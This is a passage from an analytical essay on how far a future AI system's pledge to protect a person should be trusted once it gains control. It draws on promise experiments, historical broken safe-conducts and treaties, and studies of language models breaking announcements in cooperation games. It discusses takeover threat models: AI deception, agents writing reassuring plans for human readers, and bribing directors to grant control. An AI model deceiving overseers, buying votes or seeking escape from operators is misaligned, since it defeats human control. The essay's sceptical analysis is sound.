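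*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* is more sceptical. In its trust game, people who wrote promises behaved better even when their messages never reached the other player. But average cooperation didn't fall when the researchers banned promises from the messages. They conclude that promises don't make people trustworthy, and that cooperative people are more likely to send them. This is hard to reconcile with Vanberg's table, in which promisers were no kinder than anyone else to people they hadn't promised anything. Perhaps any friendly exchange creates some loyalty to the other person.

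On either account, a student's promise is evidence of what the student will do. If promises only reveal who is cooperative, that is because some people who mean to cheat don't bother to promise, or don't like to. An AI system that means to cheat may have no such reluctance, in which case its promise is not evidence of what it will do.

Like an agent in control, Vanberg's choosers gained nothing by keeping a promise, because their partners never learned what they had chosen and no two people met twice. Most kept it anyway, giving up 4 of their 14 euros, or 29%, a far larger share than an agent in control would need to spend on two people. But they chose only minutes after promising, and in that time they hadn't gained power over anyone for life or changed their minds about anything important. Even without such changes, 27% broke their promises.

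### Larger prizes and slippery words

On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two finalists played for a jackpot that often ran to thousands of pounds. Each secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that player took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything. They could talk before choosing, and almost everyone hinted that they would split. In an earlier study of the show with the economist Richard Thaler, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder found that contestants split about 53% of the time.

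Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, studied how contestants worded their statements. Some made a flat promise, such as "I will split." Others attached a condition ("I'll split if you do") or left the promise implicit ("I just want us both to go home happy"). Contestants who used conditions or hints were less likely to split. The three researchers favour the explanation that people who plan to steal dislike telling an outright lie, so they choose words they can later defend as true.

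By this standard, the android's "I'll be good to you" is a poor promise, since an agent could defend almost any treatment as good. Anna should ask for a plain, unconditional statement of what the agent will do. If it keeps giving hints and conditions instead, she has some reason to doubt it. She learns much less if it agrees, because the method catches only liars who are reluctant to lie outright, and a language model's training data may have included the study.

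### Two safe-conducts

In 1414 Sigismund, the king of Germany, encouraged the Czech preacher Jan Hus to defend his teachings before a church council at Constance. Hus had powerful enemies there, so Sigismund promised him a safe-conduct, a letter telling the king's subjects to let him travel, stay and return freely. Hus arrived in early November. The cardinals imprisoned him later that month, before Sigismund had reached the city.

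Sigismund protested and threatened to leave. The churchmen replied that a king's letter could not shield a heretic from a church court. Sigismund gave in because he needed the council to end a dispute among three rival popes. The council condemned Hus, and the authorities burned him on July 6, 1415. Historians still disagree about whether the letter promised protection from a lawful verdict or only from attack on the journey, an ambiguity that careful drafting is supposed to prevent.

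Hus could not enforce the promise himself, and his supporters in Bohemia could punish Sigismund only after he broke it. When Sigismund inherited the Bohemian crown in 1419, they fought him for most of the rest of his life, which did him great harm but did not help Hus. Sigismund was also weak enough for other people to pressure him into breaking his word. Nobody could pressure an agent in control this way, but before it has control, its makers could order it to neglect Anna, and it might give in as Sigismund did.

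A century later Emperor Charles V faced nearly the same choice and kept his word. He had given Martin Luther a safe-conduct to the imperial assembly at Worms in 1521. When Luther refused to take back what he had written, some advisers urged Charles to seize him, but Charles let him leave. But the promise covered only 21 days of travel, and Charles then declared Luther an outlaw. Luther survived because another ruler, Frederick of Saxony, hid him in a castle. Frederick and other German princes could have made trouble for Charles if he had arrested Luther, so it is hard to know how much honour influenced his decision.

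### Asylum for Charles Taylor

In August 2003 rebels were besieging Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, and a war crimes court in neighbouring Sierra Leone had indicted Liberia's president, Charles Taylor. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, offered him asylum if he stepped down. Taylor resigned and flew to Nigeria, where he lived in a villa in Calabar. Other African governments and the United States supported the arrangement because it would help end the war.

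The asylum lasted a little over two and a half years. By 2006 Liberia was at peace and had elected a new president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who asked for Taylor's return. The United States also pressed for a trial. In March Obasanjo announced that Liberia was free to take him. Taylor disappeared from his villa, and Nigerian officials caught him days later near the border with Cameroon. The court convicted him in 2012 and sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

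Taylor had given up his army and his office in return for the promise, so by 2006 he had nothing left to bargain with. The governments that might have held Nigeria to it now wanted him in court. Obasanjo could say he hadn't broken his word, since he had indicated earlier that he would respond to a request from an elected Liberian government. Many people will feel he did the right thing anyway, given what Taylor's victims had suffered. An agent might likewise abandon Anna for reasons that look good to everyone except her.

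Some hosts keep protecting the exiles they take in. Zimbabwe took in Mengistu Haile Mariam, the fallen dictator of Ethiopia, in 1991, and refused to give him up even after an Ethiopian court convicted him of genocide in 2006. Mengistu had nothing left to bargain with, but he had helped Robert Mugabe's movement during its war for independence, and Mugabe, who ruled Zimbabwe until 2017, seems to have felt indebted to him.

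In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric studied how the risk of prosecution affects such bargains. He found that leaders responsible for atrocities used to go into exile about as readily as other leaders, but have been about six times less likely to do so since 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. A ruler who no longer trusts offers of asylum has more reason to stay and fight, even if the particular host would have kept its word.

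### Allies and treaties

*If Anyone Builds It* adds cases in which the stronger side of a bargain no longer needed the weaker one. The East India Company promised Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal, that it would support him as nawab, the ruler of the province. He held his troops back at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and the Company put him on the throne. Three years later it replaced him with his son-in-law. The Company had kept its word by making him nawab, but it soon ruled Bengal in practice, so the title was worth much less than he had expected. Similarly, the agent could promise Anna a position and later strip it of any power.

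The United States broke some of its treaty promises to Native American nations outright. In 1791, when fighting the Cherokee on the frontier was still dangerous, the United States guaranteed them the land they had left. By the 1830s settlers far outnumbered them, and Georgia wanted the land. The Supreme Court ruled against Georgia in 1832, but the state ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee west, and thousands died. The government relied on a newer treaty, in which a small Cherokee faction had in effect released it from its promise against the wishes of most of the nation.

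The United States has kept only part of another treaty. In 1794 it promised the Six Nations of the Iroquois that it would never claim their land and would give them $4,500 worth of goods every year. It still sends them cloth every year, but in the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam and flooded about 10,000 acres belonging to the Seneca, one of the six nations. An agent that places a small value on its word would behave this way, keeping the promises that take little effort and breaking one that stands in the way of something it wants.

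Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that European powers broke such agreements because they had no spotless reputation to lose, and because they may have stopped feeling moral concern for foreigners who could no longer threaten them. People everywhere have some notion of a promise, but not every culture has extended it to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their deals with tribes, and that many rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters.

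We can't tell from these stories how often such promises are kept, because historians write about a king who lets a preacher burn, while an uncle who quietly raised his dead sister's children may appear only in a parish register. The cases are more useful for showing how promises fail. Except in Mengistu's case and perhaps Luther's, the protection lasted about as long as somebody powerful wanted it to.

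### Models given a promise to keep

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six games that economists use to study cooperation. In one version of a fishing game, three fishermen share a lake and each chooses to catch between zero and five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The researchers gave the model a record of what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and instructed it to maximise its payout. On average, the models broke from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

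The headline figure makes the models sound more treacherous than they were, because Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements and the models hadn't promised anything. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that abandons an announcement it didn't make would probably abandon its own too. But there is reason to doubt this, because the students in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises much more often than they honoured other people's.

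Many of the deviations also hurt nobody. Suppose the model announces that it will catch two fish, and the other two fishermen have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake, but the study counts that as a lie. On average, the model deviated 72.9% of the time when it could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could gain only by harming the group. The second figure is a better measure of betrayal, but even that may be too high for our purposes, since the model had instructions to maximise its payout. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that people don't feel guilty about bluffing in poker, because the other players don't expect the truth.

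To find out whether the models noticed that they were departing from their announcements, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the reasons the models gave for 20,428 deviations. In about 54% of the deviations, the reasons didn't acknowledge the departure. That share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano and was above half for only four of the nine models. The grades therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which says that most models broke promises without any sign of awareness. The grading also has oddities. In one printed example, the model argues that it should honour its commitment and catch no fish, although according to the record it caught five.

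The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have weighed its announcement without mentioning it. But if some models do forget their word when they see a better move, Anna has to consider the danger of forgetting as well as lying. An agent could pass every test for deceptive intent and still leave her unprotected because it didn't think of its pledge when it chose what to do.

### Models that make their own promises

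In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models chose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The table shows how often agents departed from their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

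| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (five people split a restaurant bill) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar (a night out is fun only if under half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (the fishing game) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (one person must give up a gain, or all lose) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods (contributions grow and everyone shares them) | 26% | 20% | 88% |
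| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranges from perfect honesty to near-total deviation. No model in their figures quite covers that range, since Claude's highest rate is 62% and Llama's lowest is 10%, but the spread is still very wide. Someone who had watched Llama in the fishing scenario would have badly misjudged how it behaves in the restaurant scenario, and switching between those scenarios is a much smaller change than gaining control of the world.

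Incentives explain part of the spread. In the Weakest Link game, an agent that promises more effort than it gives only lowers its own reward along with everyone else's. The five Claude agents promised full effort and gave it in every round. Like the two people in the corridor, they had no reason to mislead each other.

The Diner's Dilemma is harder, because each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all five do better if everyone orders the cheap one. The GPT agents nearly always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. Breaking their promises this way left them all better off, with each earning 2.99 per round, compared with 2.00 for each GPT agent.

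Claude's behaviour in that game is the most instructive for judging a pledge. All five agents misstated their orders in the first round, but only 6% of announcements were false in the next, because the agents kept ordering the expensive dish and mostly stopped claiming that they wouldn't. An agent can therefore build a good record of honesty by truthfully announcing selfish plans, and such a record wouldn't show that it would keep a generous promise.

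When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to. In groups where every agent ran on the same model, about four in five broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan when it made them. Nearly all of GPT's and Llama's broken announcements in the restaurant were planned this way. The clearest exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% were planned and the agents mostly changed their minds after hearing the others.

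This is encouraging if people can read an agent's private plans, because they could catch many false promises before anyone relied on them. But Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is also text the model has produced, and may not reflect what drives its choice. They also asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. An agent that knows people read its plans also has a reason to write reassuring ones.

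An agent that trusted other agents' announcements could earn much less than they did. When a single Llama agent, announcing first, shared the restaurant bill with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round while they averaged 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. The result depended on which agents shared the table, though, since two Llama agents with three GPT agents earned far more than the GPT agents did.

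Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4, playing repeated games, stopped cooperating for good after another player let it down once. Anna may well let the agent down at some point in twenty years. A pledge that ended the first time she did would give her little protection, even if the agent had kept it until then.

### The case nobody has observed

None of these studies or stories shows whether an agent keeps a promise to particular people once its goals have changed and nobody can punish it. Vanberg's students could cheat without being punished, but their goals were much the same as when they promised. Obasanjo's circumstances had changed a great deal, but he still had to consider neighbours, voters and a powerful ally. The language models were playing for points against agents identified only by labels, and the researchers could stop them at any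 time.

An experiment could come closer. Researchers might have a model promise to protect a particular person in a long simulation, train it further on something unrelated, and then give it a chance to gain by failing to protect that person when it had good reason to believe nobody would find out. They could compare it with an identical model that had made no promise and another that had inherited the promise from a different system. The person would have to be fictional and the model's power over them simulated, and a capable model might realize that neither was real.

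## Turning the answers into an expectation and a decision

Anna Novak can't look up her chance of being safe, but she can ask how much the pledge should raise it. The pledge may be evidence that the agent already cares about her, as the brother's "I will" might show his sister that he loves the children. It may also create an obligation that the agent will honour. A brother who has never liked children might bring up these two because he told his sister he would. Pooling, where every system makes the same promise, weakens the promise only as evidence of care, because it can still bind the systems that keep their word.

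### What the words reveal

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that a system already cares enough to protect her. Call such a system a protector. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance after she hears the pledge:

P(protector | pledge) = P(pledge | protector) × P(protector) / P(pledge)

P(pledge) is the share of all systems, protectors or not, that would make the pledge. Suppose there are 10,000 systems, of which 500 are protectors. If 99% of the protectors and 95% of the others would make the pledge, Anna would hear it from 495 protectors and 9,025 others. Protectors are 495 of those 9,520 systems, so hearing the pledge raises her estimate from 5% to about 5.2%.

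If only 20% of the others would make the pledge, Anna would hear it from 1,900 of them, and the chance that she is dealing with a protector would rise to about 21%. The protectors behave the same way in both cases, so the rise comes entirely from fewer of the others making the pledge. To reach even odds, she would need a pledge that only about 5% of the others would make.

She would learn more from a refusal to promise than from the pledge in the first case. Only 5 protectors and 475 others would refuse, so a refusal should lower her estimate from 5% to about 1%.

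Promises between people do carry evidence of this kind. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015), pairs of people in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once for money. The cooperation rate was 21% when the players met only after choosing, 43% when they could first talk for two minutes but make no promises, and 77% when they could first say anything. The paper attributes about 74% of the total rise to players recognising whether their partner was cooperative, and the other 26% to promises committing the people who made them.

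On those figures, commitment explains about 15 of the 34 points that promises added, and most of the rest came from what the promises revealed. But the players could see each other's faces and may have disliked lying. Anna can't count on either with a machine.

### What the promise adds

To measure obligation separately, researchers have to get some people to promise and similar people not to, then compare what they do. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered American online workers either 5 cents or 15 cents. Some could take the 15 only if they promised to give 5 back later, and were told at the end that there was no penalty for keeping it. Of those who typed "I promise" and took the money, 95% paid. In a control group that could return money but hadn't promised to, 33% paid back as much.

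People who disliked the promise could take the smaller sum, so the promisers may have been a slightly more honest group, but that can't explain much of the gap. Even if we count everyone who turned down the 15 cents as a cheater, about 80% of those offered the promise paid, compared with about 31% of the control group. The results from a third group do more to weaken the case for promises. The researchers asked its members to return 5 cents, without using the word "promise", and 74% did. Much of the effect therefore came from a clear request, and promising added roughly twenty percentage points.

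The result held up with more money. When workers took $2 and promised to return $1, 89% of those who had understood the task paid, compared with 11% of the controls. But the trust game in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* showed no such effect. The field experiment in *I'll Be There* used small changes of wording in an invitation email to get more people to promise to turn up. Its estimate of the effect was positive but imprecise. People probably feel bound by their word, but how strongly seems to depend on the setting.

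For an AI system, Anna has to make up the numbers. Let *d* be the chance that the system really has a disposition to keep its promises, *l* the chance that this disposition lasts until the system has control, and *m* the chance that the system then acts on the promise as she meant it. Let *b* be the chance that it protects her for some other reason if the promise fails. If the promise guarantees protection whenever all three conditions hold, her chance of protection is

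*dlm* + (1 − *dlm*)*b*

If *d* is 25%, *l* is 40%, *m* is 90% and *b* is 2%, the promise works with probability 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 9%. In the other 91% of cases she still has her 2% chance, which adds 1.8 percentage points. Her total chance is about 11%, compared with 2% if the system had promised nothing.

The pledge can work in both ways at once. The 2% in the earlier example would fit a 5% chance that the system cares about Anna and a 40% chance that, if it does, it goes on to protect her. If nearly every system would make the pledge, *b* stays at about 2% and the total at 11%. If only a fifth of uncaring systems would make it, *b* rises to about 8% and the total to about 17%, provided that caring about Anna and keeping promises are independent.

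### Which number matters most

All four numbers are guesses. No AI system has yet gained control, so nobody can have measured them for that case. The table varies one number at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | If lower | Anna's chance | If higher | Anna's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise-keeping is real (*d*) | 25% | 1% | 2.4% | 60% | 23% |
| It lasts (*l*) | 40% | 5% | 3.1% | 80% | 20% |
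| The system acts as she meant (*m*) | 90% | 50% | 6.9% | 100% | 12% |
| Protection for another reason (*b*) | 2% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 55% |

The last input can change Anna's prospects the most, but when it is high, the pledge adds little. If *b* is 50%, her chances are 50% without a promise and 55% with one. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's guess that a small motive to keep people alive probably exists and is probably enough should therefore care less about pledges than someone who expects the worst, at least as far as bare survival goes.

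Because *d*, *l* and *m* are multiplied together, doubling any of them would add the same amount to Anna's chance. *d* deserves the most work because she knows least about it. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it near zero for human-style honour, while someone impressed by the online workers might start above a half. If *d* is 1%, her chance would rise by only one percentage point even if the other two were certain.

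How people obtain a promise may also affect *d*. Kaarel worries that an otherwise honourable AI might feel free to promise insincerely if refusing would be very bad for it, especially if it thought the threat was unfair. Most people feel much the same about a promise made at gunpoint. If a company threatens to delete any system that won't promise, every system might promise without feeling bound by it. Kaarel suggests that people could let a system that refuses live on.

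Some of the most honest systems may refuse anyway, because they aren't sure they can deliver. Suppose that only 60% of promise-keepers would make the pledge, while every other system would. Hearing the pledge should then lower Anna's estimate of *d* from 25% to about 17%, and her chance of protection would be about 8% instead of 11%. She would do better to ask for something a careful system could honestly accept. Kaarel proposes letting it promise to do its best, with no blame for an honest failure. But a promise to try is easier to keep badly.

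The 40% for *l* corresponds to a 5% risk of losing the disposition each year for eighteen years. *The Persistent Power of Promises* (Ederer and Schneider, 2018) found that messages, mostly promises, raised cooperation and trust by about 50% even when three weeks passed before anyone had to act on them. But three weeks is a short time, and the participants didn't become more intelligent during it. Kaarel thinks that an ordinary person given quick ways to improve their own mind would probably do it badly, and might come to see friends and family roughly as they used to see ants. Kaarel also thinks that a careful person near the top of the human range could avoid this, so *l* could be high as well as low.

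Kaarel thinks any precise wording of the promise will turn out to be a stupid way of putting what people wanted, while a vague one such as "be nice to us" leaves the AI to work out what it means. A value of 90% for *m* may therefore be too high, since it would be right only if the system rarely ends up with something like the people-zoo.

### What depends on believing it

An estimate of 11% is more than five times as good as 2%, but whether Anna should act differently depends on what she can gain or lose. In the two-step game she got 5 if she granted control and the system kept its pledge, −10 if it broke the pledge, and 0 if she refused. If *P* is the chance that it protects her, granting control is worthwhile only if

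5*P* > 10(1 − *P*)

which means that *P* has to be more than two thirds. At 2%, granting control is worth −9.7 to her, and at 11% it is worth −8.4. The pledge has improved a terrible bet, and she should still refuse it. To get past two thirds with *b* at 2%, she would need *d*, *l* and *m* all to be about 87%.

Those payoffs are made up, and the real ones are probably more lopsided. If she would lose a hundred times as much by being wrong as she would gain by being right, *P* would have to exceed 99%. No argument for believing AI systems' promises comes close to supporting a probability that high.

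If a system is going to gain control whatever Anna does, she no longer has the option of 0, so going from −9.7 to −8.4 is an improvement, and she might as well ask for a promise. Believing the promise does her little harm if it only helps her sleep. It becomes harmful when she starts to rely on it without noticing. She might stop supporting work on keeping AI systems under human correction because she thinks that she, at least, will be all right. A company might likewise skip a month of tests because the system has been so reassuring. In both cases, people have given something up in return for the promise without deciding to.

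It is also risky to ask several systems what they would do for people and choose the one that offers the most. Kaarel, who credits the idea to Matt MacDermott, points out that dishonourable systems can offer anything, since they don't intend to keep their promises. If an honourable system would really leave people half of everything, it has to bid half, and a dishonourable one can outbid it by offering 99%.

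Suppose nine in ten systems are honourable. If Anna picks one at random, she has a 90% chance of getting an honourable one. If she instead takes the best offer from ten systems, she will get an honourable one only if all ten are, and the chance of that is about 35%. A very generous pledge should therefore make her more suspicious, unless she has a separate way to exclude systems that would say anything.

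### Promises to the people who can say yes

The chair of an AI company has more reason to doubt a personal pledge than Anna does. A system that doesn't care about either of them gains nothing by promising to protect Anna, who has no say in whether it gets control, but the chair's vote could be worth the whole future to it. The two cases of Bayes' rule fit this contrast. If 95% of uncaring systems would promise to protect the chair but only 20% would bother with Anna, the same sentence raises the chair's estimate to 5.2% and Anna's to 21%. (This assumes that the system chooses its promises with some purpose. A chatbot that promises everyone everything gives neither of them any evidence.)

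A pledge to protect a few people can do harm even when it is sincere. Suppose a system promises to protect the directors who decide whether to release it, and will keep that promise but treat everyone else badly. The directors may then have good selfish reasons to release it, and everyone else would be harmed without having had a vote, much as a water company's customers are if its inspector takes a bribe.

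Buying a group's consent may be even cheaper than buying one person's. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for very little and cover it with houses, which would make all three worse off. Two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that neighbour's vote is decisive.

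The same offer works on a board of three directors. Suppose each would lose 10 if an AI system gained control. The system promises each director a favour worth 1 for voting yes, and protection worth 10 if that vote decides the outcome.

| The other two directors | This director votes no | This director votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | 1 |
| One votes yes, one votes no | 0 | 1 |
| Both vote yes | −10 | −9 |

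Voting yes is better by 1 in every row, so all three directors vote yes. Two yes votes would have been enough, so none of the votes was decisive and the system owes nobody the large protection. Each director ends up with −9, when all could have had 0. The system has gained control in return for three small favours, without breaking a promise. Agreeing beforehand to vote no wouldn't help unless the directors could enforce the agreement, because each would still do better by voting yes.

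A director deciding alone would be harder to bribe, because that director's vote is always decisive and the system would have to deliver the full protection. Requiring all three to agree has a similar effect. Dal Bó also finds that nearly free bribery fails if voters can make binding agreements with each other, or if voting the wrong way could have other consequences for them, such as losing the next election. Secret ballots can help because the briber can't tell whom to reward. But a system that expects to control the archives may expect to find out how everyone voted, and if the directors think so too, secret ballots won't help.

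This works only if the directors believe the system's promises. Dal Bó assumes that the briber's promises are credible, and suggests that a large company dealing with one legislature after another would keep them to protect its reputation. A system on its way to taking control has no future deals that depend on its reputation. The directors would therefore be foolish to sell it their votes, but people who depend on the directors have little assurance that they will realize this.

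A theory of how rulers gain and lose allies gives them another reason to refuse. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies governments in countries where no institution can enforce a political promise. A group can rule only if it can beat its rivals and no smaller group inside it could take and keep power. Imagine a junta whose three members command 300, 400 and 500 soldiers. The two weaker members could together throw out the strongest, but then the one with 400 soldiers would throw out the one with 300. The weakest member foresees this and won't join the plot. The same reasoning stops the other two plots, so the junta survives.

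A director who helps an AI system into control is in the same position as the officer with 300 soldiers. Together they may be strong enough to push everyone else aside, but afterwards the system is far stronger than the director, who has already given it the only help it needed. The theory assumes that the stronger partner will strike whenever it gains by it, though an agent that valued its word might not. But the director would be relying entirely on *d*, *l* and *m*, with nothing left to bargain with.

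Anyone who has a say in granting control and receives a private pledge should tell the other decision-makers about it, and should probably leave the decision to people who haven't received one. We expect the same of a judge who has been offered a house by one side. Another useful question is whether the recipient would still vote yes if the pledge named two strangers instead.

### Saying please to a chatbot

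Some people try to earn protection before any system has offered it. According to Scientific American, a running joke since ChatGPT's release has been that people should be nice to chatbots or suffer in the coming uprising. The publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom in December 2024, and 12% reportedly said they were polite to AI because of a possible robot uprising.

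The news reports disagree about who the 12% were. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, from Future itself, calls them 12% of respondents, but its detailed figures don't support that. Only 51% of the Americans surveyed used AI. Of those users, 67% were polite, and 18% of the polite users mentioned an uprising. Multiplying 67% by 18% gives 12% of American AI users, or about 6% of all the Americans surveyed. The British results are almost the same, at 12% of users and 5% of everyone surveyed.

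Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* fits this reading. It lists 55% who were simply polite, 12% who mentioned the uprising, 20% who preferred to be brief and 13% who saw no point in manners. These add up to 100%, so they leave out people who don't use AI. It also calls the fear "tongue-in-cheek" and reports that the share who mentioned it fell from 18% in the previous poll. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* gives the 12% as a share of polite American users, alongside 82% who were polite because it is nice. By TechRadar's account, those two groups make up all the polite users, so the 12% should be 18%.

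Probably few of these people were serious, but the idea that machines will remember is more popular than the survey suggests. In a June 2024 Talker Research poll of 2,000 Americans (*48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*), 39% thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account somehow. The respondents had signed up to answer surveys online, so they may not represent the country.

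For politeness to protect Anna, five things would have to happen. A record of it would have to survive and still be linked to her rather than to another Anna Novak. The system that gains control would have to have that record and look at it. It would need something like gratitude. It would have to count "please" as a kindness even from someone who said it out of fear. The gratitude would have to be strong enough to make it protect her, perhaps decades later. If each had a 50% chance, independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

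Politeness lacks both advantages a pledge can have. Anna's manners are no evidence that the system cares about her, and the system hasn't accepted any obligation to her, because it hasn't promised her anything. Her manners don't single her out either. Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI* reports a March 2026 poll in which 86% of 2,000 American office workers who used AI said they were polite to it. One of them hoped to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over". A system that had room for only 10,000 people would need another way to choose among everyone who had been polite.

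A system kind enough to save Anna for saying please would probably save her even if she had forgotten to, and a system that didn't care about people would ignore her manners. Courtesy could make a difference only with a system in between, which would protect people only if they had been polite. Such a system is possible, but nobody has given a good reason to expect one.

Saying two extra words takes little effort, and most polite users in the survey said them because they thought it was nice. But someone who took seriously the idea of earning a system's gratitude might conclude that a larger favour ought to earn more of it, and help the system escape its operators. That person would have given the system everything it needed from them before getting anything in return, without even a promise.
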